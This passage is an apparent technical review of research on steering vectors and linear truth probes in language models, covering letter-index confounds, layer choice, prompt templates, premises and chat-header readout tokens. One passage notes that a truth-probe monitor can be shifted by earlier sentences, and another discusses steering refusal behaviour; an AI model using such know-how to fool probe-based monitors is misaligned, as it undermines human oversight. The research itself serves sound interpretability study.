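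Moving down the network worked better than moving to an earlier position in the prompt. Gao and colleagues repeated the letter test with final-token directions from four depths. They rescaled them all to match the length of the one at 75% depth, so that length could not explain a larger effect. The table continues on the probability scale, and its last column is the index effect minus their reported "index advantage".

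| Depth | Effect with the original letters | Index effect, new letters | Meaning effect, new letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | −0.048 |

At 50% depth, the final-token direction moves the model towards the answer's meaning about twice as strongly as towards its old letter, but at 75% the letter effect is larger. A researcher who picks the layer with the largest gain under the extraction template would choose 75%, where almost none of the gain remains when the letters change. The meaning effect at 50% is also many times larger than that of the content-end direction, even though the final token comes after the options and can encode them.

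The last column gives −0.021 at 75% depth, while the position test gives +0.017 for what appears to be the same direction, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. A gap of 0.04 is too small to overturn the result at 50%, but it leaves the sign at 75% uncertain. A slightly negative value can also occur without steering pushing the model away from the concept. The average covers the five new assignments but not the original one, so a direction that followed only the letter would score minus one fifth of its index effect, which is −0.043 here.

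A probing experiment on multiple-choice science questions helps explain why the change happens between the middle and late layers. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes to identify the winning option from the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then reassigned the letters, kept the option texts in order, and tested the same probes without retraining. In the middle layers, at the line break right after the options, the probes still identified the position of the winning text but failed to identify its new letter. In late layers, at the tokens of the answer prompt, they identified the new letter, but their accuracy on the text's position fell sharply.

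Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first picks an option and later attaches the letter to it. If a steering vector is added before the letter is attached, later layers can still convert a push towards "expected" into whichever letter stands for it in that prompt. A fixed vector added after that point can only favour the same letters, whatever they stand for. The timing roughly fits other models too. When Wiegreffe and colleagues copied final-token vectors between prompts with different correct letters, the letter that Olmo 7B Instruct would output depended mainly on layer 24 of 32 (75% of the depth).

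The middle layers are not a safe choice in every model. Llama and Mistral already favoured the old letter at 62.5% depth, while Qwen and Gemma switched to it at deeper layers. No single depth separates meaning from letter in all four models, and Gao and colleagues did not test any layer below the halfway point.

### The part of the direction that moves the letters

To see which part of the late direction carries the index effect, Gao and colleagues computed gradients. For a given prompt, let $z_C-z_A$ be the difference between the model's output scores for C and A, and let $g$ be the gradient of this difference with respect to the final-token vector. Adding $\alpha v$ to that vector changes the difference by approximately

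$$\Delta(z_C-z_A)\approx\alpha\,g^\top v,$$

so only the part of $v$ along $g$ matters for small steps. The gradient varies from prompt to prompt. They collected gradients for all pairs of letters over many training prompts and used singular value decomposition to find a few perpendicular axes that capture at least 90% of the squared length of gradients from other prompts. Between 4 and 16 axes were enough, depending on the model, in a space of several thousand dimensions.

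Any direction $v$ then splits into a part inside this small subspace and a part perpendicular to it, $v=v_\parallel+v_\perp$. The part inside the subspace had 15.4% of the squared length of $v$ but produced 96.3% of the index effect when the researchers added it alone. The perpendicular part had the remaining 84.6% and produced 1.0% of the effect.

These figures are not very surprising, because the subspace consists of the directions that change letter scores and the index effect is a change in letter probabilities. A vector outside the subspace can therefore have almost no index effect. The comparison with random vectors inside the subspace is more informative. They changed the answer probabilities about as much overall as the inside part did, but their index effect was only 0.009, compared with 0.207. The extracted direction must therefore line up with the particular letters that marked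 the classes at extraction.

Deleting the inside part does not leave a clean concept direction. The remaining perpendicular part had a meaning effect of 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the full direction, and rescaling it to full length raised the effect only to 0.007. So most of the direction's length is useless for steering at this layer, whether towards the letter or the meaning.

Gao and colleagues also built a vector that contains nothing about social norms, by subtracting the model's output weights for the source letter from those for the target letter. When scaled to the same length as the extracted direction, this vector produced 71% of the index effect. A steering gain measured with the original letters is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the concept.

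### Averaging over letter assignments

The letter depends on the combination of class and template, so averaging over templates should remove its effect. Gao and colleagues used the same training pairs to extract a direction under each of the six assignments, then averaged the six directions into a mapping-balanced direction.

The average was shorter than the directions that went into it, with 65% to 80% of their mean length and 75% on average. This permits an estimate of the cross-template cosine, which the paper does not give. If six vectors have equal length and an average pairwise cosine of $c$, their mean $\bar v$ satisfies

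$$\frac{\lVert\bar v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}=\frac{1+5c}{6}.$$

A length ratio of 0.75 gives a cosine of $c\approx0.47$, and ratios from 0.65 to 0.80 give cosines from 0.3 to 0.57. Changing which letter stands for which label therefore turns the final-token direction in late layers by about 60 degrees on average.

The researchers rescaled the average to the original length, then repeated the 108-condition test. The table gives the index effect minus the meaning effect, in log-likelihood, so a negative value means the meaning effect is larger.

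| Model | Original direction | Mapping-balanced direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |
| All models | 0.58 | −0.96 |

The balance shifts towards the meaning in every model, and only Mistral still slightly favours the old index. With the original letters, the gain falls from 4.62 to 1.26. After allowing for the rescaling, this is close to the earlier estimate of about 1.0 for the part due to meaning, so most of the lost gain probably came from the letter. The test uses the same six assignments that went into the average, which favours the balanced direction.

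The balanced direction also did better when the model answered with the label itself, such as "expected", instead of a letter. The gain was 3.91, against 2.85 for the original direction. But a control direction from prompts that merely named a label, with no scenario, reached 2.62, so a vector for the word "expected" would also do well on this measure. Neither the original nor the balanced direction made the models better at ranking a pair's two contexts, such as the chef's and the engineer's. With the balanced direction, ranking accuracy was 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points lower than with random vectors. This test is demanding for steering because the same vector is added to both prompts, and nothing makes it act only where the context calls for it. Still, the balanced direction has lost most of its dependence on the letter, but it seems to raise the "expected" option more or less everywhere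 without making the model more sensitive to norms.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) had already given evidence that balancing letters has limits. The researchers extracted CAA vectors at the answer token for 40 datasets and randomised whether A or B marked the target behaviour. They also randomised "Yes" and "No" where those were the options. They then measured how steeply the score difference between the two options rose as they increased the steering multiplier.

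The slope still depended on the target option's letter. Steering worked better with B for one corrigibility dataset and with A for a dataset on a model's awareness of being a language model. "Yes" was also generally easier to promote than "No". In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. In some of these, the letter and the Yes/No wording explained much of the variation.

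These results are compatible with the letter having cancelled out of the vector, because balancing doesn't ensure that the model responds equally to the vector when the target is A and when it is B. Tan and colleagues therefore distinguish this bias from a model's ordinary preference for a letter. Recalibrating the output scores would correct that preference but not the uneven response to steering.

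Letter-balanced CAA vectors keep their steering effect, on average, when the option letters are swapped. Gao and colleagues reproduced the published vectors for hallucination and refusal in two Llama-2 chat models and exchanged the letters of the two options. The steering effect was between 94% and 110% of its original size. In open-ended replies, which have no option letters, the hallucination vector increased hallucination, but the refusal vector did not increase refusals, so its effect was confined to the multiple-choice format.

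Balancing may also leave the concept mixed up with the model's own preferences. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, averaged option scores over balanced orders to find which answer a model preferred, then steered Gemma-3-4B with a fixed vector built to favour correct answers. On questions about social bias and safety, the vector favoured whichever of the correct and wrong answers the model already gave more probability. A direction can therefore be independent of letters and row order and still promote the answer the model already preferred. This is a particular concern on a task like NormBank, where the models are wrong about half the time.

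### Qwen and Social Chemistry 101

Qwen's result tracked the meaning more than the old letter in the 108-condition test, but the layer sweep showed the opposite at the same depth, which makes the result hard to interpret. The sweep used only A/B/C and the probability scale. Two thirds of the conditions in the larger test used other identifiers, and Qwen's index effect fell from 2.66 with A/B/C to 0.43 with 1/2/3. The change of identifiers may explain the reversal, although the difference in scale could also contribute.

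Results on a second dataset, MNLI, suggest that Qwen is a real exception. The task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen favoured the meaning under all five new letter assignments, with an average margin of 1.97 in log-likelihood, while Gemma, Llama and Mistral all favoured the old letter, by 3.09, 1.27 and 2.65. Accuracy on the task doesn't seem to explain the difference. Gemma answered about 65% of the MNLI questions correctly, well above chance and within Qwen's range of 61% to 83%, yet it favoured the old letter most strongly.

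On Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges an action as bad, ok or good, the meaning effect averaged over the four models was larger than the index effect under every new assignment. On the probability scale, the meaning effect ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 and the index effect from −0.02 to 0.10. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that letter-following varies across tasks and evaluation settings, and they note that this test differed from the NormBank test in several ways, including the layer.

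The apparent difference between tasks may be another effect of depth. The Social Chemistry 101 runs used layer 16 in Llama and Mistral and layer 20 in Gemma, about half depth, whereas the NormBank runs used layers 23, 23 and 31. NormBank directions also favoured the meaning at half depth. Only Qwen kept its NormBank layer, and Qwen is the model that also favoured the meaning on MNLI. Without a run at 75% depth on Social Chemistry 101, depth can't be ruled out as the explanation.

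## A question and an answer cue added to a statement

Gao and colleagues kept their directions fixed and changed the template only at test time. Testing whether the direction itself changes requires extracting it again under each template. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) did this for truth in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained a probe at every layer, always on the final token, under two templates. The first is a bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The second puts "Is the following correct?" on the line before the same statement and "Answer:" after it, which moves the final token from the statement's full stop to a colon.

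The experiments used two Llama models and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Unless another model is named, the results below come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The nine tasks fall into three groups.

| Group | Task | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Factual retrieval | Plain statement | The city of Paris is in France. |
| | Negated statement | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
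| | Conjunction | Two plain statements joined by "and" |
| Counting | Two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| | Five cities | The same, with a longer list |
| | Six cities | Counts for two countries at once |
| Arithmetic | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

Each task has between 1,000 and 2,000 examples, half true and half false, with 30% set aside for testing. The probes are logistic classifiers without a bias term, trained on mean-centered activations.

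### Cosine and transfer between the two templates

In the early and middle layers, the directions from the two templates had low cosine similarity on every task. For factual retrieval they were almost perpendicular. The similarity was higher in the last layers for counting and arithmetic.

Poulis and colleagues also tried a question about whether the statement was true or false, one about whether the model was able to evaluate its truthfulness, and a version of the second for arithmetic. Directions from any two of these question templates were highly aligned, despite the different wording. The low cosine with the bare template is therefore unlikely to be an accident of training. With 1,116 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, many weight vectors separate the classes, so two probes could point in different directions by chance, but then the probes from the question templates should also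 have differed from each other. All these templates also end in "Answer:", though, so their alignment could come from the cue as easily as from the questions.

The researchers measured transfer by comparing the bare-statement probes' AUROC on bare test statements with their AUROC on the question template at the same layer.

- On arithmetic, the AUROC fell but did not collapse. The largest drop was for single operations at layer 12, where the probe reached only about 0.65 even on its own template.
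- On plain and negated statements, it fell sharply at some layers and much less at others.
- On all three counting tasks, the loss was consistently large.

The cosine similarity between directions doesn't predict how well they transfer. For factual retrieval, the directions were almost perpendicular, but AUROC fell sharply only at certain layers. For counting, the directions were better aligned in late layers but still transferred badly.

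The distance between the classes may explain part of this. Suppose the activations in each class scatter equally in all directions with standard deviation $\sigma$ (and follow a normal distribution), and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the class means under the new template. A direction at an angle $\varphi$ to $\Delta$ then has

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\varphi}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

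where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are $20\sigma$ apart, a direction with a cosine of only 0.1 still reaches 0.92. If they are $3\sigma$ apart, the best direction reaches 0.98 and the one with a cosine of 0.1 gets 0.58. At layer 25, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance in plain statements and about 1% in the five-city task, so plain statements probably have much more room for a badly aligned direction. Arithmetic was also at 1% or below, though, and it transferred better than counting, so this can't be the whole explanation.

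A transfer loss can also occur without rotation. With the questions added, probes could not separate true from false until a later layer, and the best AUROC they could reach was sometimes lower. The delay was largest in the two-city task. Before that later layer, a probe trained on bare statements fails on the question template because no linear direction would do well there. The fair comparison is with a probe trained on the question template at the same layer.

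Adding a question also improved transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations separated true from false in factual retrieval with a mean AUROC of 0.96 on bare statements and 1.00 with a question. A probe trained on two operations transferred weakly on bare statements but reached 0.96 with a question. In the Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly in probes trained on counting and tested on factual retrieval. Transfer to the harder counting tasks remained weak even with questions. A probe trained on two-city counts had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counts, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city counts.

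It is unclear whether the final token after "Answer:" simply encodes the coming "yes" or "no", which would look the same for a city and an equation. When the question is whether the model can evaluate a statement, the literal answer is always "yes", yet the direction still lined up with the others. But the model's answer may depend on whether the statement is true rather than on the literal question, and Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse its outputs.

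### Which of the added words matter

The comparison so far changes the text before the statement, the text after it and the final token all at once. Poulis and colleagues ran four controls to separate the effects of these changes. They did not run the condition in the last row of the table.

| Text before the statement | Text after it | Final token | Cosine with the bare-statement direction | What the condition isolates |
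|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the following correct? | Answer: | colon | low | nothing; everything changes |
| Is the following correct? | Answer. | full stop | low, almost the same curve | the identity of the final token |
| Is the following correct? | none | the statement's full stop | high | the question without the cue |
| Green table running bright. | Answer: | colon | low in most layers, but higher than with the question | extra words and the cue, without an instruction |
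| Read the following sentence. | Answer: | colon | low in most layers, but higher than with the question | an instruction that does not ask about truth, and the cue |
| none | Answer: | colon | not tested | the cue alone |

Replacing the colon with a full stop made almost no difference, so the rotation doesn't come from the final punctuation mark. When the answer cue was removed and the question was kept in front of the statement, the direction was close to the one from bare statements.

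The condition without the cue can also be understood as a change of readout position. Because of the causal mask, the "question only" condition gives exactly the same vectors as reading the complete question template at the content-end token. Within one prompt, then, the truth direction is close to the bare-statement direction at the full stop, but for factual retrieval it is nearly perpendicular to the bare-statement direction two tokens later, at the colon. Poulis and colleagues present the control as evidence that the question alone is not enough to cause the rotation. The control equally supports reading at the end of the content. The causal mask does not guarantee that the direction stays close at the full stop, because here the added text comes before the readout.

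The two prefixes that don't ask about truth have the same number of tokens as the question. With the cue, they also turned the direction away from the bare one, though less than the question did. Much of the rotation seems to come with any prompt that ends in "Answer:", and asking about truth seems to add to it. But every control with a cue also has a prefix, so the cue's own share can't be calculated. If "Answer:" after a bare statement gave the same cosine as the random prefix with the cue, the random words would have contributed nothing. If it gave a high cosine, the rotation would require both a prefix and a cue.

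Another useful control would add two unrelated tokens after the statement. Without it, we can't tell whether the word "Answer" itself changes the direction or whether any token after the statement would. Any such token may well store information about truth along different axes than the full stop does.

The answer cue can rotate the direction without making it more general. With the random or neutral prefix and the cue, transfer between tasks was similar to that for bare statements, and it improved only with the questions. A researcher who wants one truth direction for several kinds of task may therefore have a reason to keep the question and accept the rotation.

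### Early layers and negated statements

With bare statements, probes for plain facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, so this result alone gives no reason to prefer one of those layers over another. When Poulis and colleagues applied these probes to negated statements, the AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning that the probes ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified negated statements well.

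An AUROC near 0 requires a strong signal with the wrong sign. That signal could plausibly be whether the city and the country belong together. Paris and France do, so "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" would both score high, even though the second is false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot distinguish this association from truth. Poulis and colleagues say more generally that early probes may capture surface features.

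They followed the change with a decomposition from earlier work by Bürger and colleagues, who had described truth in terms of two directions, one general and one dependent on *polarity*, that is, on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false, and let $p$ be $+1$ for affirmative and $-1$ for negated. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

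$$\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P,$$

where $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ the polarity-dependent one. The mean difference between true and false is $2(t_G+t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G-t_P)$ for negated ones. These have the same form as $a+g$ and $a-g$ for two templates, with $t_P$ as the interaction, so a direction from one polarity points the wrong way for the other when $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$.

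| Layer | Share of truth-related variance, general direction | Share, polarity-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | larger than the polarity share | falling |

If the two directions are roughly perpendicular and these shares stand in for their squared lengths, the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions would be about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. That fits an inversion ending soon after layer 10. Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12, which they chose using a rule based on the variance between and within classes. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure found there is a stage the model passes through, not a lasting property of how it represents truth.

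High accuracy under one template therefore does not show that a layer's truth direction will work under another. Layers 4 and 16 look equally good on plain statements, and the difference appears only with a second set of prompts. Testing with negation is not enough either, because a layer that handles "not" correctly can still have a different truth direction at the colon than at the full stop. In the middle layers, where the polarity problem had largely gone, the directions for factual retrieval still differed greatly between bare statements and the question template.

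The right depth also depends on the task. The directions for plain facts, negations, conjunctions and two-city counts changed a lot in the middle of the network and then stayed fairly similar from layer to layer. Truth in arithmetic and in the longer counts became separable only in later layers, and their directions settled less clearly. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the two-city task behaves like retrieval because the model can simply check both cities. Counting became difficult at three cities, and longer lists added little further difficulty.

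### Premises and documents placed before a statement

In the "question only" control, putting a short question before a statement barely turned the direction. That question has no bearing on whether Paris is in France, but earlier text is often relevant to a statement. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed premises before a hypothesis and tested whether probes responded to them as they should. For instance, the premise could be that December falls in New York's winter, and the hypothesis that New York's days are shortest in December.

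The prompts call each sentence "correct" or "incorrect", and the researchers read the activation at the full stop after that word. They trained one set of probes on prompts without premises and another on prompts with premises marked as correct, then tested both sets on prompts with and without premises. They used Llama-2 7B and 13B, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. Their datasets were EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions, and SNLI, a set of descriptions of pictures that the model can't see.

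The control premises either had their letters replaced with random ones or had no bearing on the hypothesis. Both kinds count as padding here. Each control's score is the absolute change it caused in the probe's probability, divided by the change that a real premise caused. A score of 1 means that the padding changed the probability as much as a real premise did. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B at the layer where each probe was most accurate on hypotheses with a real premise.

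| Dataset and probe | Premises in training | Accuracy | Effect of gibberish | Effect of an unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, mean difference | no | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| EntailmentBank, mean difference | yes | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| EntailmentBank, logistic | no | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| EntailmentBank, logistic | yes | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| SNLI, mean difference | no | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.06 |
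| SNLI, mean difference | yes | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| SNLI, logistic | no | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| SNLI, logistic | yes | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The directions transfer well when judged by accuracy. A logistic probe trained without premises reached 0.93 on EntailmentBank, compared with 0.96 for the probe trained with them. An unsupervised probe that Schouten and colleagues introduced transferred much less well, reaching 0.63 when trained without premises and 0.87 when trained with them. So the extraction method also affects how much a direction depends on the template.

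Accuracy doesn't show the full effect of padding. When the logistic probe was trained without premises, a line of random letters could shift its scores as much as a relevant premise. Padding also shifts the scores for the "correct" and "incorrect" versions of each hypothesis by different amounts. The researchers combined the two scores so that a shift common to both would mostly cancel, which leaves largely the difference between the shifts.

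Training with premises roughly halved the logistic scores on both datasets, but this overstates the improvement because real premises also have a larger effect on probes trained this way, which increases the score's denominator. On EntailmentBank, a real premise moved the average probability by about 0.27 for the logistic probe trained without premises and by about 0.41 for the one trained with them. Multiplying these figures by the gibberish scores gives rough estimates of 0.28 and 0.21 for the shifts caused by gibberish. This calculation is crude because the published scores are averages of ratios, but the absolute effect of gibberish seems to have fallen by only about a quarter.

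Schouten and colleagues found that, at every layer, any probe that beat chance was sensitive to the premises. In Llama-2-13B, they also moved the activations of a premise backwards along the truth direction in layers 8 to 14. The probability of a hypothesis that followed from the premise then dropped by up to about ten percentage points, and that of a contradicted hypothesis rose. A premise's position along the direction therefore partly determines the position of a later statement. If a monitor reads at the content-end token, an earlier false sentence in a conversation can change the score of a later one, which is sometimes appropriate.

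In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the rotation directly. They used longer passages, such as fact-checking articles and film synopses, and four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each statement had four prompts, which told the model to support or refute it, with or without the passage. At the final token, they subtracted the activation for the false completion from the activation for the true one, then calculated the angle between the difference vectors with and without the passage.

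In the early layers, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle between them started to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the smaller Qwen and SmolLM models, it was smallest between layers 20 and 25. After that, the angle barely changed on most datasets, but in three models it rose again for political claims and for passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training. The contradictory passages also turned the vector more than passages that agreed with the model's knowledge.

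The angle never reached zero, which Adarsh and colleagues take as a sign that the model keeps statements with and without context distinct. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they calculated an angle for each statement and then averaged the angles. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared truth direction and an independent, prompt-specific component of equal length. Two such vectors have a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, even though the truth direction is the same in both. Averaging the vectors first would remove most of that angle. The shape of the curve is more trustworthy than its height, and it again favours the middle of the network over the early layers.

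In their prompts, the text at the end stays the same and only the passage in front is new. Poulis and colleagues' question template adds a new ending, and with that template the retrieval directions did not converge in the middle layers. The tasks and models differ, but the two results are compatible with the ending influencing the direction more than the text in front does, as the controls also suggested.

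### Changes inside the statement

Reading at the content-end token does not protect against changes in the statement's own wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) inserted typos or stray punctuation marks into statements, negated them, rearranged their clauses into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They read activations at the statement's final token in ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, on four datasets.

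They trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on the same version. The experiment therefore tests whether truth can still be read from the activations at all, not whether the old direction still works. They used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model, as a common scale for the alterations, and fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity. The table gives the slope of this line for linear probes on simple true/false statements and on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

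| Model | True/false statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −3.35 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −1.20 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most slopes are negative, so unusual wording makes true and false statements harder to separate even for a probe trained on that wording. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the unaltered true/false statements. The decline was just as steep on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly. Translation made the probes less effective without raising perplexity much, so unfamiliar text is not the only cause of the decline.

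Comparing the sizes of the slopes is riskier. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with a single predictor can't lie outside −1 to 1. The values must still depend on how much perplexity varies in each model, so a large model that assigns fairly high probability to all the texts could have a steep slope without losing more AUROC. A flat slope isn't proof of robustness either. The researchers left the 1-billion-parameter Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall. The zero slopes for Gemma 3 4B, which also have a standard error of zero, may mean the linear probe never learned the task.

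The choice of layer may also explain some of the decline. Haller and colleagues tested six layers in most models, picked the best one on the unaltered statements and kept it for the altered ones. A later layer could have done better if typos delay the model's representation of a statement's meaning, much as the questions delayed the separation in Poulis and colleagues' two-city task.

Negation, by contrast, left the AUROC of the activation probes unchanged. This need not contradict the inverted probes of Poulis and colleagues, because the two experiments differ in training data and layer. Haller and colleagues trained on negated statements before testing on them, so a reversed direction would not lower the AUROC. They also read most models at layer 16 or later, well past the layers where Poulis and colleagues found the inversion. Negated statements thus remain separable even where a direction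 learned from affirmative statements ranks them backwards, and training a new probe for every template would hide this failure of a fixed direction.

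## Four chat-header tokens compared on 512 concepts

Poulis and colleagues found very different truth directions at a statement's full stop and at a colon two tokens later. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared tokens that are even more alike, the four that make up the assistant header at the end of every Llama chat prompt, none of which is part of the content. They kept the data, extraction method and model (Llama-3.1-8B) the same and varied only which of the four tokens they read. For one class of concepts, the steering score fell from 74.5% at the first header token to 9.3% at the second.

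### The prompts and the score

The 512 concepts come from the benchmark in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025). They fall into five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, topophiles (people who love a particular place), personas such as Aristotle, experts in academic fields, and moods.

For each concept, the researchers used 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it." Each statement follows the question "What are your thoughts on the following statement?" Half of the prompts start with a prefix meant to activate the concept, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." The other half have no prefix.

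At every layer, the researchers trained a recursive feature machine (RFM) to tell the two halves apart from the activations at one header token. An RFM first fits a nonlinear function $f$ that predicts the label from the activation. It then averages the outer products of the function's gradients over the $n$ training examples:

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top.$$

The prediction changes most along the top eigenvector of $M$. The method refits $f$ with more weight on directions along which the prediction changes more, repeats this several times, and returns the final top eigenvector as the concept's direction.

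The researchers tested the directions by adding them at all tokens in layers 2 to 32 and asking the steered model five questions per concept. For the fears, one question was "What is the scariest thing in the world?" GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed the concept. The researchers tried six steering strengths and counted the best result for each question. The percentages below average these results over questions and concepts, so they are not the share of concepts expressed in every answer. Fixing one strength in advance would likely give lower scores.

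### Scores by concept class

The paper calls the header's opening and closing markers start_header_id and end_header_id. The table's last row is for a rule that can pick a different header token at each layer.

| Readout | Fears | Topophiles | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
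| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Attention-guided rule | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

The opening marker has the best average of the four fixed tokens. It beats the closing marker by 64 points on fears but loses to it by 26 points on moods. The closing marker looks nearly perfect on moods and hardly works on fears, so testing either class alone would be misleading. The earlier benchmark study used the closing marker for everything.

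All four tokens come after the whole user message, so each can attend to the prefix. The difference must therefore lie in what information the model moves to each token and in what form. Some sample replies hint at this difference. Steered towards a fear of bacteria with the vector read at the closing marker, the model wrote about being trapped in a never-ending nightmare but didn't mention bacteria. Steered towards a fear of blood with the vector read at "assistant", it wrote about a monster that feeds on its victims' screams. Steered towards a behavioural economist with the vector read at the line break, it answered as a cognitive psychologist.

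In these replies, the vector carries the general type of concept but not the particular object or field. A mood has no such object, which may be why the later header tokens do so well on moods. This is only a guess from a few samples that the researchers picked to show failures. It also doesn't fit the results for experts, which were higher at the closing marker than at the opening marker even though an academic field is as specific as a fear.

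### Choosing the token by its attention to the prefix

With four tokens and 32 layers, there are $4^{32}$ ways to choose one token per layer, far too many to test by steering. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead used attention as a cheap sign of where the concept is active. A token's attention weights sum to 1. The rule works as follows at each layer $\ell$:

1. Run the model on every prompt that has the prefix.
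2. For each header token, add up the attention weights that it gives to the prefix tokens.
3. For each header token, keep the highest total over all the prompts.
4. Read the header token with the highest value.

If $\mathcal H$ is the set of four header tokens, the prefix occupies positions 1 to $P$, and $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(x)$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$ in prompt $x$, this is

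$$t_\ell=\arg\max_{t\in\mathcal H}\;\max_i\;\sum_{j=1}^{P}A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(x_i^+).$$

The formula leaves out that a real layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights.

Because the rule takes the inner maximum over prompts, a single prompt can decide which token it picks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opening marker gives the prefix 0.40 of its attention in one prompt and 0.10 in another, while the closing marker gives it 0.30 and 0.28. The rule picks the opening marker, but a version that averages over prompts would pick the closing marker, with 0.29 against 0.25. When tested, the averaging version scored only 73.1% on average because it did much worse on topophiles (52.7%), although it did better on personas (68.3%).

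The rule mostly chose the opening marker for fears and the closing marker or the line break for moods. These tokens also worked best for those classes. The opening marker beat the rule by 1.8 points on fears, but no other fixed token beat it in any class. The closing marker tied with the rule on moods and came within 0.2 points of it on personas.

Differences this small are probably noise. When the researchers repeated the attention-guided test with a wider range of steering strengths, the score for topophiles dropped from 78% to 73%. The score is the best result across all strengths tested, so if the wider range included the original strengths, as their list suggests, the drop must come from variation between runs in the model's replies or GPT-4o's verdicts.

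Even if one knew the best fixed token for each class in advance, the average would be only 73.5%. The rule's advantage over this average comes almost entirely from the experts, where the rule scored 78.6% and the best fixed token scored 54.7%. Experts may need different tokens at different layers or for different fields, but the class averages don't show which. The rule's choice can change between neighbouring layers. For Aristotle in Llama-3.3-70B, it used the closing marker at layer 17 and the line break at layer 18.

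Davarmanesh and colleagues also tested a more obvious rule, which reads the token where the activations with and without the prefix differ most in length-based distance. It improved steering less than attention did. They suspect that a large difference can come from things unrelated to the concept, such as token positions.

The paper's headline figure of about 95% reflects changes to both the readout and the training labels. Moving the readout from the closing marker to the attention-guided tokens raised the average from 49.3% to 78.2%. The researchers then used *soft labels*, training the RFM to predict how much attention the token gives to the prefix instead of a 1 for every prompt with a prefix. This raised the average to about 95%, with the same range of strengths for both kinds of label.

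They also used attention to rank layers for steering. For each head and prompt, they shuffled the chosen token's attention weights 500 times to test whether the prefix received more attention than expected by chance. In the 8-billion-parameter model, layers 5 to 20 scored highest and the first and last few layers scored near zero, but steering all the layers still worked best. The ranking measures attention to the prefix at each layer, not how well the layer's contrast pairs agree with one another.

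### Other extraction methods and models

The researchers repeated the whole comparison with four other extraction methods. The table gives the averages over the five classes.

| Method | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Attention-guided rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 78.2% |
| Logistic regression | 55.1% | 26.8% | 44.6% | 41.5% | 69.7% |
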